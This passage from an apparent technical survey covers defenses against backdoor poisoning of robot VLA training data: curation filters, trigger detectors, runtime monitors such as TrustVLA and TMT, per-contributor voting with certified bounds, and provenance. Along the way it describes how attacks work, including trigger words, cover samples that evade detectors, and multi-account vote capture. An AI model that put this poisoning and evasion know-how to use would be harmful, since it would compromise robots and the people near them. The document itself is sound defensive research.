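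QoQ rescales its gradients, so the argument about small gradients doesn't apply to it. Updates from clean and poisoned data often conflict in ordinary mixed training, which might help QoQ detect poison, but it keeps only the best match among the trusted steps, which tends to hide conflicts, and then averages over the episode. If 20 of the 450 steps in a dropped-load episode are bad and score −0.5, while the rest score 0.8, the average is still 0.74. An honest but clumsy demonstration could easily score lower. Demo-SCORE's classifier takes only the robot's joint positions as input, so it can't react to a mug or a strange word.

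These methods would be more useful after an incident. If a robot has repeatedly failed when a mug was on the table, its owner can record those failures and look for the demonstrations that made the failed actions more likely. Lee and colleagues used failed trials in a similar way for ordinary errors. Using 5 successful and 15 failed attempts to open a cabinet as the reference, they subtracted the scores for similarity to failure, and the filtered data produced a better policy. Nobody seems to have tried this on a backdoor, but it would at least give reviewers a short list of episodes to watch.

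### The cost of discarding rare demonstrations

A filter strict enough to remove a few poisoned episodes would also remove many good ones. Suppose a score detected poison as well as the nearest-neighbor score detected early release, with an AUROC of 0.86, and that the scores of good and poisoned episodes followed bell curves of equal width. Discarding the worst-scoring quarter of the 22,900 community episodes used to train smolVLA would remove about 5,700 episodes. Each poisoned episode would have an 80% chance of being removed, so the filter would remove all three of an attacker's episodes only about half the time. To remove all three with 95% probability, the maintainers would have to discard about 72% of the pool.

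The losses wouldn't be spread evenly. Filtering by outlier score removes uncommon demonstrations, including recoveries from near misses and those recorded in kitchens that nobody else has filmed. Filtering by length removes demonstrations by careful operators and those that begin from difficult positions. Chen and colleagues warn that their method may reduce the range of situations a policy can handle, and they recommend it for the final stage of training on one task, not for pretraining on a broad dataset.

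Favoring unusual demonstrations does not solve the problem either. When Xu and colleagues selected demonstrations for varied paths, they kept 75, of which 51 came from the least skilled operators and only two from the most skilled. Training on this selection gave a 41.7% success rate, well below the rate for each of the three random subsets they tried.

Filtering can strengthen an attack. If a filter removes half of the Lego study's 320 clean episodes and keeps the three poisoned ones, the poisoning rate rises from 0.9% to 1.8%. With a fixed number of training steps, the policy trains on each poisoned step about twice as often. SCIZOR could have a similar effect when it removes duplicates, since this thins out common clean behavior and keeps rare behavior.

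Maintainers can avoid most of these problems by using scores to decide which episodes people review first, rather than which to delete. A reviewer who opens a low-scoring episode can tell a clumsy grasp from an unfamiliar but sensible one, and can ask the contributor about anything strange. Maintainers could also publish the scores with the data and let each user choose a cutoff, since a laboratory training for one task can discard much more than one training a general policy. Neither approach would flag a well-made poisoned episode, because it would not score low.

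## Detectors designed to find triggers

Security researchers have been searching the training data of image classifiers for backdoors since 2018. Unlike curation scores, their methods are designed to find traces of the trigger, but they rely on labels and other features of image datasets that pooled robot datasets mostly lack. If screening fails, a robot's owner can still monitor the policy's internal activity while the robot runs and stop the robot when that activity looks abnormal.

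### Outliers among images with the same label

The two oldest methods are spectral signatures and activation clustering. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) explains that each starts with a labeled dataset and a network trained on all of it, including the poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker wants the network to classify any image containing a red square as a dog. The attacker adds the square to pictures of horses and labels them "dog". The images labeled "dog" now include real dogs and a few marked horses, and the network may arrive at that label differently for each group.

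To look for that difference, both methods use each image's representation, the list of numbers that one of the network's late layers computes for it. Activation clustering splits the representations for each label into two groups and checks how clearly they separate. For spectral signatures, a program subtracts the label's average representation $\mu$ from each representation $h_i$ and finds the direction $v$, a vector of length 1, in which the results vary most. Each image then gets the score

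$$s_i=\big(v^\top(h_i-\mu)\big)^2$$

and the defender discards the images with the highest scores.

If a share $\varepsilon$ of the images with a given label carry the trigger, and the trigger shifts their representations by a distance $D$, the difference between images with and without the trigger adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ in the direction of the shift. The method works when this makes it the direction with the most variance, because $v$ then points toward the poison.

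Labels help a great deal here. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. If an attacker poisons 1% of them and gives them all the same label, the poisoned images make up about 9% of the images with that label. Without labels, $\varepsilon$ would be 1%, and the trigger would have to move the representation nearly three times as far to add the same variance.

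Gao and colleagues point out that spectral signatures also requires knowing the poisoning rate, because the defender has to decide how many images to discard. Both methods assume that the two groups separate. An attacker can blur this separation by adding cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct label. One attack of this kind evaded both methods.

### Following the loss during training

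Gao and colleagues propose Telltale, which tracks how well a network fits each sample during training. The defender trains a model on the suspect dataset as usual and records every sample's loss after each epoch, or pass over the data. The method requires no samples known to be clean. It relies on the assumption that a poisoned network learns two tasks, the ordinary one and the backdoor, and that their losses behave differently. Poisoned samples had lower losses than clean ones in some experiments and higher losses in others, so no simple rule separates them.

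Telltale therefore analyzes the shape of each sample's loss curve. It drops the epochs before training has settled, compresses the rest with a small neural network, and uses a Fourier transform to break the result into frequencies. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups samples that have enough close neighbors. DBSCAN can return a single group, which matters because most datasets contain no poison. When Gao and colleagues used a method that always makes two groups, it flagged about half of a clean dataset.

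When a square patch was added to 1% of CIFAR-10 images, Telltale found 99.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. It flagged 1.24% of the images in an unpoisoned copy. In two tests that used words as triggers, it found 99.4% of film reviews with a planted misspelling and 95.4% of short questions with the ordinary word "Do" added at the front, and it wrongly flagged less than 0.4% of clean samples in each test. Against an attack with cover samples, it found 95.3% of the poisoned samples but wrongly flagged 1.97% of the clean ones.

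The test closest to robot data involved estimating people's ages from photographs. Gao and colleagues put a white square on 1% of the training photographs and changed the age to 50. Telltale found all of them and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the others, so it can work when a model predicts a number instead of a class. But the model predicted only one number per photograph, and the poisoned photographs all had the same target. The Lego attack also has a fixed target, a single pose, but an attack that drops a load in the middle of an otherwise normal motion does not.

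Detection also seems sensitive to the processing steps. Without the Fourier transform, detection on CIFAR-10 fell to 83% and false flags rose to 40%, so a maintainer could not assume that the published settings would work on a new kind of data.

### Clusters that a person names

*Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents LABOR, a method that combines clustering with human review. It needs a labeled dataset and a known number of categories. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the labels, and separately groups the images into as many clusters as there are categories, without using the labels. A person looks at a few images from each cluster and names it. If the classifier calls an image "dog" but the image is in the cluster named "horse", LABOR removes it. This works because the clustering doesn't use the false label, so a horse with a red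 square added as a trigger is still grouped with other horses.

Naming the clusters takes little effort. If a share $p$ of a cluster belongs to its main category and the person looks at $n$ random images, the majority gives the right name with probability

$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

For $p=0.8$ and $n=15$ this is 99.6%, so ten clusters take only 150 images.

The drawback of this simplicity is that LABOR discards a lot of clean data. In one test, 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images carried the trigger, and LABOR removed 5,253 images, at least nine in ten of them clean. After retraining, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 11.7%, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. On a dataset with 200 categories, where the clustering was only 70% accurate, Luo and colleagues had to remove 28,579 of 100,000 images. In a robot pool, the recordings that fit no cluster well would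 often be the rare ones, which are harder to spare than photographs of common objects.

LABOR also relies on the attacker having changed the label, so it would miss a trigger added to correctly labeled images, which is the equivalent of adding the red square to correct driving. Luo and colleagues suggest adding another detector, ASSET, for such attacks. But when Gao and colleagues ran ASSET on a clean dataset, it flagged 37% of the images.

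### The same methods on demonstrations

Searches turned up no published test of these methods, or of any other backdoor screening, on robot demonstrations or VLA fine-tuning data, so their performance there can only be inferred. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of a related family of robot models, considers the classical defenses still relevant but calls for checks that cover whole sequences and several types of data, since poison may hide in the transitions between steps. Another reason for caution is that spectral signatures is harder to apply to source code than to images, according to *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025).

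Demonstrations have no class labels, but the recorded action, such as the gripper opening or closing, can sometimes stand in for one. In the workshop attack by Zhang and colleagues, the gripper opens mid-lift, while in honest episodes it opens over the target. Activation clustering might separate these two cases, although it would group honest operators' accidental drops with the poison. Grouping by action would fail for the Lego attack. Honest operators presumably never hold the planted pose for long, so nearly all the steps in that group would be poisoned, leaving too few honest steps for comparison.

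The age test suggests that continuous actions are less of an obstacle for Telltale. But in policies trained by flow matching, such as smolVLA, the loss depends on random numbers drawn for each measurement, so a step's loss varies even if the model hasn't changed. The defender would have to measure every step with the same random numbers after each epoch. Telltale also used 13 or more epochs after training had settled, and someone training on a large pool may never make that many passes. A maintainer could avoid this problem by training a small policy just for screening.

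At 30 frames a second, neighboring frames in an episode are also nearly identical, so any unusual episode adds hundreds of similar frames and could form a cluster of its own. Scoring whole episodes avoids this, but averaging can hide a dropped load, as it does in curation scores. Scoring each episode by its most unusual second would keep the drop visible but flag more unpoisoned episodes.

Differences between laboratories are probably the biggest problem. Suppose one laboratory supplies 20% of a pool, and its cameras and robots move the representation by a distance $D$. This adds a variance of $0.2\times0.8\times D^2=0.16D^2$. To add as much variance, a trigger in 1% of the pool would have to move the representation about four times as far, and a trigger in only three of 22,900 episodes would have to move it about 35 times as far. The direction $v$ would therefore separate the laboratory's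 episodes from the rest, and the defender would discard them.

Maintainers could avoid that by running the detector separately on each contributor's data. Three poisoned episodes among 100 good ones would then make up 2.9% of its input. But an honest contributor who records in two kitchens will also produce two clusters, and an account that uploads only poisoned episodes may produce just one. The average community dataset, with about 31 episodes, may also be too small to cluster.

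Even an imperfect detector could help by selecting episodes for people to review. If Telltale wrongly flagged 1.24% of smolVLA's 22,900 community episodes, reviewers would have about 284 to watch, or a little over an hour of video. LABOR's use of human reviewers may carry over better than its automatic removal. A program could cluster the recordings without using their instructions and show a reviewer several from each cluster side by side. The reviewer should quickly notice a group of frozen arms, or a robot doing a task that isn't in the instruction, and might notice that the same mug appears whenever the robot drops something.

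### Watching the policy while it runs

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, assume that the poison has already got through. The owner has a finished policy, can read its internal activity, and records a few clean runs where the robot will work. TrustVLA then measures, for each patch of the camera image and each layer of the network, how much evidence the network has for its possible outputs. If the network has $V$ possible output tokens and gives token $k$ the score $z_k$, the uncertainty at that patch is

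$$u=\frac{V}{\sum_{k=1}^{V}\left(e^{z_k}+1\right)+V}$$

This value falls from 1/2 toward 0 as the evidence grows. It normally varies from patch to patch, because a table edge and a brick give the network different information, but in the backdoored models that Fu and colleagues examined, a trigger made it nearly uniform across the image in the late layers. TrustVLA combines this sign with two others into one score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set on the clean runs.

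After an alarm, TrustVLA searches for the cause. It picks small image regions that receive more attention in the late layers than elsewhere in the network, masks them one at a time, and recomputes the score. If masking a region of at most 16 patches, about 6% of the image, returns the score to normal, TrustVLA fills in the region from its surroundings and the robot continues. Otherwise, the robot should stop.

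Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA on OpenVLA against two attacks, *BadVLA* and the one that Zhou and colleagues designed to survive clean training. TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs for the first and all 2,000 for the second, with no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs. The trigger made every run fail when there was no defense, but with TrustVLA the robot completed its task in 84% to 98% of triggered runs, depending on the attack and the set of tasks. TrustVLA lowered clean-task success by at most 1.2 percentage points. Simpler defenses, such as compressing the images or adding noise, did nothing to stop either attack.

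Recovery was less complete on a real arm with another model, π0.5. When the trigger, a purple block, was present, the poisoned policy succeeded in 1 of 30 trials on each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised this to 15 on one task and 24 on the other. Without the block, the same policy succeeded in 17 and 28 trials, respectively.

These results are less informative about pooled datasets because the attacker controls the training in both attacks. *BadVLA* also deliberately trains the network to represent triggered images very differently from clean ones, which is close to what TrustVLA looks for. A backdoor learned from contributed demonstrations may leave a weaker signal.

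*When Attention Betrays* (2026) models normal activity using about a fifth of the robot's successful episodes and flags departures from it. This assumes that successful episodes contain no trigger, which is reasonable for triggers that make the robot fail.

### Detection on unfamiliar tasks

A robot in a new kitchen produces unusual internal activity even when no trigger is present. *TMT* (2026) tested whether detectors can distinguish this activity from the activity a trigger causes. Its own detector has two parts, both trained on runs without a trigger, and either can raise an alarm. One learns what the policy's encoded inputs normally look like. The other learns to predict how the encoded input changes from one layer to the next, and flags large prediction errors as suspicious.

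The researchers trained the detectors on three LIBERO tasks and tested them on seven others, using a poisoned version of OpenVLA. Besides *BadVLA*, they used two other attacks: GoBA, in which a physical box redirects the robot to another goal, and DropVLA, in which a red dot and the word "carefully" together make it open its gripper. They also adapted TrustVLA for comparison. The table gives the percentages of triggered and clean runs that set off an alarm.

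| Attack | TMT, triggered | TMT, clean | TrustVLA, triggered | TrustVLA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

TrustVLA matched TMT on the attack it was developed against and failed on the other two. GoBA was a fair test, because its trigger is a box in view of the camera, and Fu and colleagues include such physical objects among the triggers they target. Even when the detectors could train on all the tasks, TrustVLA caught only 19% of the GoBA runs, so unfamiliar tasks don't explain its failure there. Under the same conditions, TMT caught 95%, with false alarms in 0.6% of clean runs. TrustVLA might have done better if its own developers had tuned it.

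The detector in *TMT* can't choose which pair of layers to monitor until it has had an incident, meaning a suspicious run on a familiar task that its own scores confirm as abnormal. The results for unfamiliar tasks come from after that incident. The part of the detector that doesn't depend on an incident caught only 0.6% of the GoBA runs on unfamiliar tasks. A robot that meets its first trigger on an unfamiliar task would therefore probably have much less protection than the table suggests.

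TMT doesn't change the policy's actions, so it disrupts clean tasks only when it stops the robot needlessly. At a false-alarm rate of 8.6%, a robot that does 1,000 runs a day would make about 86 false stops. If the trigger appeared in one run in 10,000, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. Alarms can also come too late. For DropVLA, the average delay was nearly six queries to the policy, each of which produces a short sequence of actions, so the robot may already have dropped what it was holding.

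On a real arm, TMT caught every GoBA run on two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm. A much simpler method that only checks whether the robot's joint states look familiar did the same, which suggests that this test was fairly easy.

### Words and starting poses

TrustVLA has nothing to mask if the trigger is a word. Fu and colleagues exclude non-visual triggers from their claims, along with whole-image filters and triggers that can't be separated from the task's own objects. A shifted starting pose changes the image slightly, but the only region to mask would be the robot's arm. At best, TrustVLA would raise an alarm and stop the robot, but nobody has tested whether it would.

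TMT could in principle react to a trigger that is a word or a starting pose, since it doesn't have to locate anything in the image. However, its only word trigger, "carefully", always appeared with the red dot, so the results don't show whether the word alone would set off an alarm, and none of its attacks used a pose. Both kinds of trigger are difficult because they resemble normal variation in how people phrase instructions and where arms start.

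Repairing the policy becomes possible once the owner identifies the trigger. *TMT* describes training a copy of the poisoned policy to behave, when the trigger is present, as the original does when it is absent. In simulation, this raised success under the trigger from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, and changed clean-task success by at most 2.2 percentage points. This repair would be a sensible next step after someone has traced a series of failures to a particular object, such as a mug.

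### A backdoor or a rare feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can detect backdoors in general, because a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without changing the labels. The trained classifier then tended to label a picture of something else "cat" when they added a hat to it. The poisoned data contained nothing false, since cats can wear hats. Some backdoors arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows.

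The same ambiguity exists in robotics. Suppose a pool contains a few episodes in which the arm freezes whenever a red lamp is on. A laboratory might have recorded them to teach robots to obey a stop signal, or an attacker might have recorded them as a way to switch robots off. The files could be identical, in which case a detector that flags one set would also flag the other.

Every detector therefore relies on an assumption about the clean data or the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned samples separate from clean ones inside the network. LABOR assumes that poisoned samples have false labels, and TrustVLA assumes that a small part of the image triggers the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues also discuss defenses that assume every feature the model needs appears in more examples than an attacker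 could submit. These defenses can guarantee protection up to a certain number of poisoned examples, but many useful features are rare. In a robot pool, the rare features would include those specific to a surgical robot that only one hospital owns.

Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Write $g(k)$ for the model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when $k$ training examples contain it. The feature's strength is then

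$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

or how much one more example changes the model. Their justification is that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, so a defender would have no reason to go after the planted one first.

The trigger word in the Lego study looks strong by this standard, since three poisoned episodes were enough to make every triggered trial fail. But a legitimate feature can be just as strong. Khaddaj and colleagues mention that one more picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves a classifier's accuracy on that breed, and the first few recordings from a new surgical robot would presumably do the same for a policy. Measuring strength also takes a lot of computation. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10 to estimate it for a single trigger. Their practical detector uses an approximation, but even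 a few dozen training runs of a VLA would be a lot for a volunteer project.

Finding out where an episode came from can often settle cases that a detector can't. If the red-lamp episodes come from a laboratory that can explain what the lamp is for and show it on the robot, the lamp is probably a safety feature. If they come from an account whose owner nobody can reach, a maintainer would be wise to leave them out.

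## Keeping contributors' data separate and traceable

A maintainer who knows which episodes came from whom can limit how much any one contributor affects a robot's behavior, even without identifying the poisoned episodes. For example, the maintainer can train a separate model on each contributor's data and combine their outputs by vote. A backdoor then ends up in the model trained on the attacker's data, and the other models can outvote it. After an attack, the maintainer can also look up what else the attacker submitted and remove it.

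### One model per contributor

*Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) develops this idea for image classifiers. Each training image carries a tag, which can be anonymous, for the person who submitted it. For each contributor, a program trains a classifier on that person's labeled images and everyone else's images with the labels removed. This semi-supervised learning uses the labeled images to learn the categories and the unlabeled ones to learn what images generally look like. When a new image arrives, every classifier labels it, and a crowd-labeling method combines their answers as if the classifiers were workers. That method could be a majority vote or Dawid and Skene's weights, but the experiments used a ranking method called OpinionRank.

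In the earlier example of marked horses labeled "dog", only the attacker's classifier would learn from the mark and the false label together. The others would also train on the marked horses, but without labels.

The tests had five contributors, of whom one, two or three were attackers. Each attacker supplied 10% of the training images, put a patch on all of them and gave them the same label. With one attacker, a classifier trained on the pooled CIFAR-10 images labeled only 12.3% of patched test images correctly. Most of those presumably did belong to the attacker's chosen category, which makes up a tenth of the test set. Separate training raised the figure to 93.4%, the same as on clean images. On a dataset of German traffic signs, it rose from 0.5% to 97.6%.

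Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images also rose, from 87.3% to 93.4%, but the separation probably did not cause the increase, because the pooled classifier was a different network trained without the semi-supervised method. Accuracy on clean handwritten digits fell slightly, from 99.0% to 97.6%.

Separate training still worked with three attackers, even though three of the five classifiers had learned a backdoor, because each attacker used a different patch and any one patch fooled only one classifier. Dawson and colleagues did not test what happens when one person runs all three accounts and uses the same patch, which would give that person three of the five votes.

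Their attackers were also easy to discount. Each attacker's labels were all the same, so a classifier trained on them would presumably give that label to almost everything. A contributor with 100 good episodes and three poisoned ones would produce a model that seems as reliable as anyone else's. That model would still have only one vote, which isn't enough to change the result if the honest models agree.

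### What a vote guarantees

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved how many bad training examples a vote can withstand. They divide the training set into parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself, and train one classifier on each part. Adding or removing an example changes one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, each vote that switches from one to the other shrinks the lead by two. The winner therefore survives any attack that corrupts at most

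$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

models. The exact theorem first subtracts one from the lead if a tie would go to the runner-up.

Suppose nine models, each trained on one contributor's data, vote 7 to 2. An attacker would have to corrupt three of the seven majority models to change the result, because corrupting two would still leave the vote at 5 to 4.

This guarantee holds whatever the trigger looks like, even if the pool already contains poison. If at most two of the nine contributors are malicious and the models vote 7 to 2, the same answer would have won if those two had submitted honest data. A robot could compute the vote lead at every step, even with a trigger in view, and stop when the lead gets too small.

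Levine and Feizi divide the data among models more or less at random, so their guarantee depends on the number of poisoned examples. If 229 poisoned episodes were divided at random among 50 models, each model would have about a 99% chance of receiving at least one. If the maintainers instead give all of a contributor's episodes to the same model, a person who submits 229 poisoned episodes controls one vote, the same as a person who submits three.

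Dawson and colleagues' method lacks this guarantee because every classifier trains on the attacker's images. Levine and Feizi have a version that also shares unlabeled images among its classifiers, but its guarantee covers only false labels because it treats the images themselves as trustworthy.

Voting lowers accuracy because each model trains on less data. The table shows this for the version without shared images. The last column gives how many examples can be added or removed with the vote still provably correct for half of the test images.

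| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

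More models allow a larger lead in principle, but past some point each model performs so poorly that the lead shrinks. Robot tasks are surely closer to CIFAR-10 than to handwritten digits in this respect. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) adds that a defender may have to train and store thousands of models, run all of them for every prediction, and collect thousands of times more data than one classifier needs.

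Sharing what the models learn from unlabeled images recovers much of the lost accuracy. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, it raised the vote's accuracy from 70.2% to 90.9%. A robotics team could similarly start every contributor's policy from the same vision-language model and separately train only the part that produces actions. The shared model must not have been trained on the pool's demonstrations, because a backdoor in it would reach every policy that votes.

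Dividing the data more cleverly may not help much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains models on overlapping parts of the data, which slightly improves the guarantee. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, training on either separate or overlapping parts is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense when the models are trained in the most data-efficient way.

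A weak guarantee doesn't necessarily mean an attack would succeed. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) reports that with 1,200 parts and 1% poisoning, overlapping parts could not guarantee any correct answers on handwritten digits. Yet with 3% poisoning and no defense, the best known attack aimed at causing errors in general lowered accuracy only from over 99% to about 90%. Backdoors do far more damage with far less poison, so the comparison is less reassuring for pooled robot data.

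### Voting on a sequence of actions

A robot acts hundreds of times per episode, and one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended voting to sequences of actions in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded episodes that include a reward for each step. The method divides the dataset into parts, keeping each episode whole, then trains a policy on each part and has the policies vote on the next action. As with images, the winning option's lead in votes determines how many bad episodes the dataset can contain without changing the choice.

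Some moments are more vulnerable than others. While the arm is carrying the brick toward the square, nearly all the policies might agree. When it is time to open the gripper, they may disagree by a few frames and leave only a small lead. Wu and colleagues try to strengthen such moments by adding up the votes from the last $W$ steps. If $n_a(s)$ policies choose action $a$ in state $s$, the robot takes the action with the largest

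$$\sum_{j=0}^{W-1} n_a(s_{t-j})$$

Including votes from earlier steps made the guarantees stronger in the Atari game Freeway, where the right action tends to stay the same from one step to the next. In Breakout and a highway simulator, voting on single steps was often better. A robot moving a brick would probably benefit from the earlier votes while carrying it, but might let go late because votes to keep the gripper closed would still count.

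*COPA* can also guarantee a minimum total reward. Its algorithm follows every sequence of actions that an attack of a given size could cause and takes the lowest total reward. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the calculation covered only 400 of 2,000 steps in Freeway and 75 of 600 in Breakout. It also requires a simulator in which the same action always has the same effect. The guarantee would therefore be hard to compute for a Lego task, where an episode has about 450 steps and the same action can have different effects because a real brick may slip.

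The policies in *COPA* choose from a short list of actions, such as up or down, while robot joints move continuously. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee a minimum average reward for continuous actions too. Their method adds random noise to the training updates, so that no single episode can affect the finished policy very much. In the simplest version, if a policy trained on clean data earns an average reward of $J$ and rewards lie between 0 and $b$, a policy trained on poisoned data earns at least

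$$e^{-\epsilon}\,(J-b\delta)$$

where $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small when the noise is strong and the attack is limited.

The noise also makes the policy worse. For a simulated running robot, the average reward fell from 96.5 to 83.4 at the highest noise level. In Breakout, it fell from 385 to 268 with one training method and from 389 to 103 with another. In return, Liu and colleagues could guarantee at least half the reward in Freeway with about 7% of the episodes poisoned. They give the figure for *COPA* as 0.008%, but that is less than one of the 976 episodes in their dataset, so the two percentages can't refer to the same data. In a more direct comparison, where policies trained with the two methods performed about equally well in Freeway, the noise method withstood about 59 poisoned episodes at an average step, compared with about 10 for *COPA*.

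These reward guarantees help less against a backdoor than the percentages suggest, because they describe how the policy performs in a clean environment, where a backdoored policy also performs well. Limiting every episode's influence should make a trigger harder to learn, but it should also make it harder to learn rare skills that honest contributors demonstrate.

### Combining joint angles

Suppose five models propose angles of 10, 11, 11, 12 and 90 degrees for one joint, and an attacker controls the last. The mean is 26.8 degrees, which none of the models proposed, while the median is 11 degrees.

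Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, turned this into a guarantee for models that predict a number. If $T$ models vote, $T$ is odd, and $m$ of their proposals are at or below some limit, the median stays at or below that limit as long as the attacker changes no more than

$$m-\frac{T+1}{2}$$

of the proposals. In the example, four of the five are below 15 degrees, so the attacker could take over one more model and the median would still be below 15. On their datasets, Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee up to half of the predictions with 1% of the training data corrupted and up to 30% with 4% corrupted.

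The median works better here than an ordinary vote. In VLAs that use 256 bins per dimension, each bin is about 0.7 degrees wide for a joint with a range of 180 degrees. The five proposals would land in four bins, with two votes for 11 degrees and one for each of the other three. A one-vote lead gives no guarantee, even though the four honest models agree to within two degrees.

But the median fails when there are two good ways to do a task. Suppose four honest models have to steer around an object, and two output −30 degrees while two output 30. The median is 0, which steers straight into the object. If an attacker controls a fifth model, the median is whatever that model outputs between −30 and 30, so the attacker can choose the exact point of collision. Hammoudeh and Lowd's guarantee still holds, because the median stays between the honest outputs.

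Choosing the proposal with the smallest total distance to the others also selects the attacker's. The attacker's proposal of 0 is 30 degrees from each of the four honest ones, for a total of 120. An honest proposal of −30 is 60 degrees from two of the other honest ones and 30 from the attacker's, for a total of 150.

A better rule might be to sort the proposals into groups of similar motions and follow the largest group. The robot would go left or right, either of which is fine, and the attacker would need two models to tie and three to win. The rule should compare short runs of actions and then stick with one side, because voting again at every step could make the robot start left and switch to right halfway. Grouping proposals for six joints at once is harder than grouping single numbers, so the rule would need testing on real arms.

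### How often contributors overlap

Voting helps only if several contributors' models can handle the same situation. At least three must agree for a vote to withstand one attacker, and at least five to withstand two.

Open X-Embodiment's 2023 release has 60 datasets for 22 types of robot, an average of 2.7 per type. O'Neill and colleagues note that the Franka arm is the most common. If 20 of the datasets were for the Franka, the other 21 types would share 40, an average of fewer than two each. So a vote might be possible for the Franka and a few other arms, but not for a typical robot.

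Counting datasets also overstates the number of independent contributors, since the 60 came from only 34 laboratories. *RoboJEPA* (2026) lists two large datasets for Google's robot, RT-1 with 87,000 episodes and BC-Z with 43,500, but both came from Google. For the WidowX arm, it lists 25,000 episodes from Bridge and 60,000 from its successor, Bridge V2, but only 5,000 from another collection. The pool has since grown to 2.4 million trajectories in version 1.1, but only 1.4 million of them show real robots manipulating things, according to *OXE-AugE* (2025).

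Even laboratories with the same robot arm rarely record the same situation. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 of the pool's datasets using features of each episode's first image and its instruction. Images from different datasets formed separate clusters with minimal overlap. No instruction appeared in more than one dataset, although many described similar skills, such as picking something up and putting it somewhere else. A given combination of robot, scene and instruction therefore usually has only one independent contributor.

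Policies trained on such data also tend to rely on the background. Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on the pool to put a spoon on a towel, a task from Bridge, but all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in RT-1. A policy trained on one laboratory's data would probably do even worse in another laboratory's kitchen, so the honest models' votes might be scattered, giving the attacker a chance to win the vote.

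Xing and colleagues recommend that future datasets share more of their objects, viewpoints and tasks. This overlap would also make voting more useful. A pool's operators could ask every contributor to record a few common tasks in addition to their own, and use voting at least for the common ones.

Medical robots have more overlap by this crude measure. Open-H-Embodiment has 119 datasets for 20 robot platforms, or about six per platform. Nelson and colleagues count 76 datasets and 618 hours from surgical systems. But if all 489 hours from CMR Surgical belong to that group, one company supplied about 79% of the hours, leaving 129 hours to train all the other contributors' models.

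### One attacker with many accounts

Community datasets overlap more in hardware, because many hobbyists own the same cheap arm. The 377 users in the *MolmoAct2* selection contributed only about 100 episodes each, very little for training a separate policy. A maintainer could instead assign the users at random to nine groups of about 42 and train one policy on each group's roughly 4,200 episodes, so that someone with one account could still corrupt only one vote.

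But opening another account is very easy. If all nine models would agree without an attack, an attacker has to corrupt five of them. With ten accounts assigned at random, the attacker would reach at least five groups about 97% of the time. Ten accounts are fewer than 3% of the users, and the team that tested eBird created 196. The maintainers should assign accounts to groups only after submissions close, because an attacker who can predict the assignments needs just five accounts.

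The reliability of a vote therefore depends on how well the pool checks who is voting. RoboCrowd's use of university ID cards made extra identities hard to get, and a pool of laboratories can give each institution one vote, however many datasets it submits. An open pool could give each account with a verified identity its own vote and have all unverified accounts share one. Beginners could still contribute, but their work would count for less.

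Maintainers can also look for accounts that belong together. Uploads from the same internet address, videos of the same table or camera images with the same dead pixel suggest a connection. Accounts from a school class would match on all three, so a match is a reason to group the accounts, but not to ban them.

### What a signed recording proves

Separating contributors and removing an attacker's data both require provenance, a verifiable record of who produced each episode, how they produced it, and what has changed since. Most pools would benefit most from adding an operator identifier, which the LeRobot format lacks. The identifier can be a random number, and the laboratory can keep the matching name. Maintainers could then compare all of one person's episodes, even if several people share an account.

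A digital signature ties the record to the data. The recording software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the video, joint positions, actions or instruction. It then signs the hash with a private key that only the contributor has. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files.

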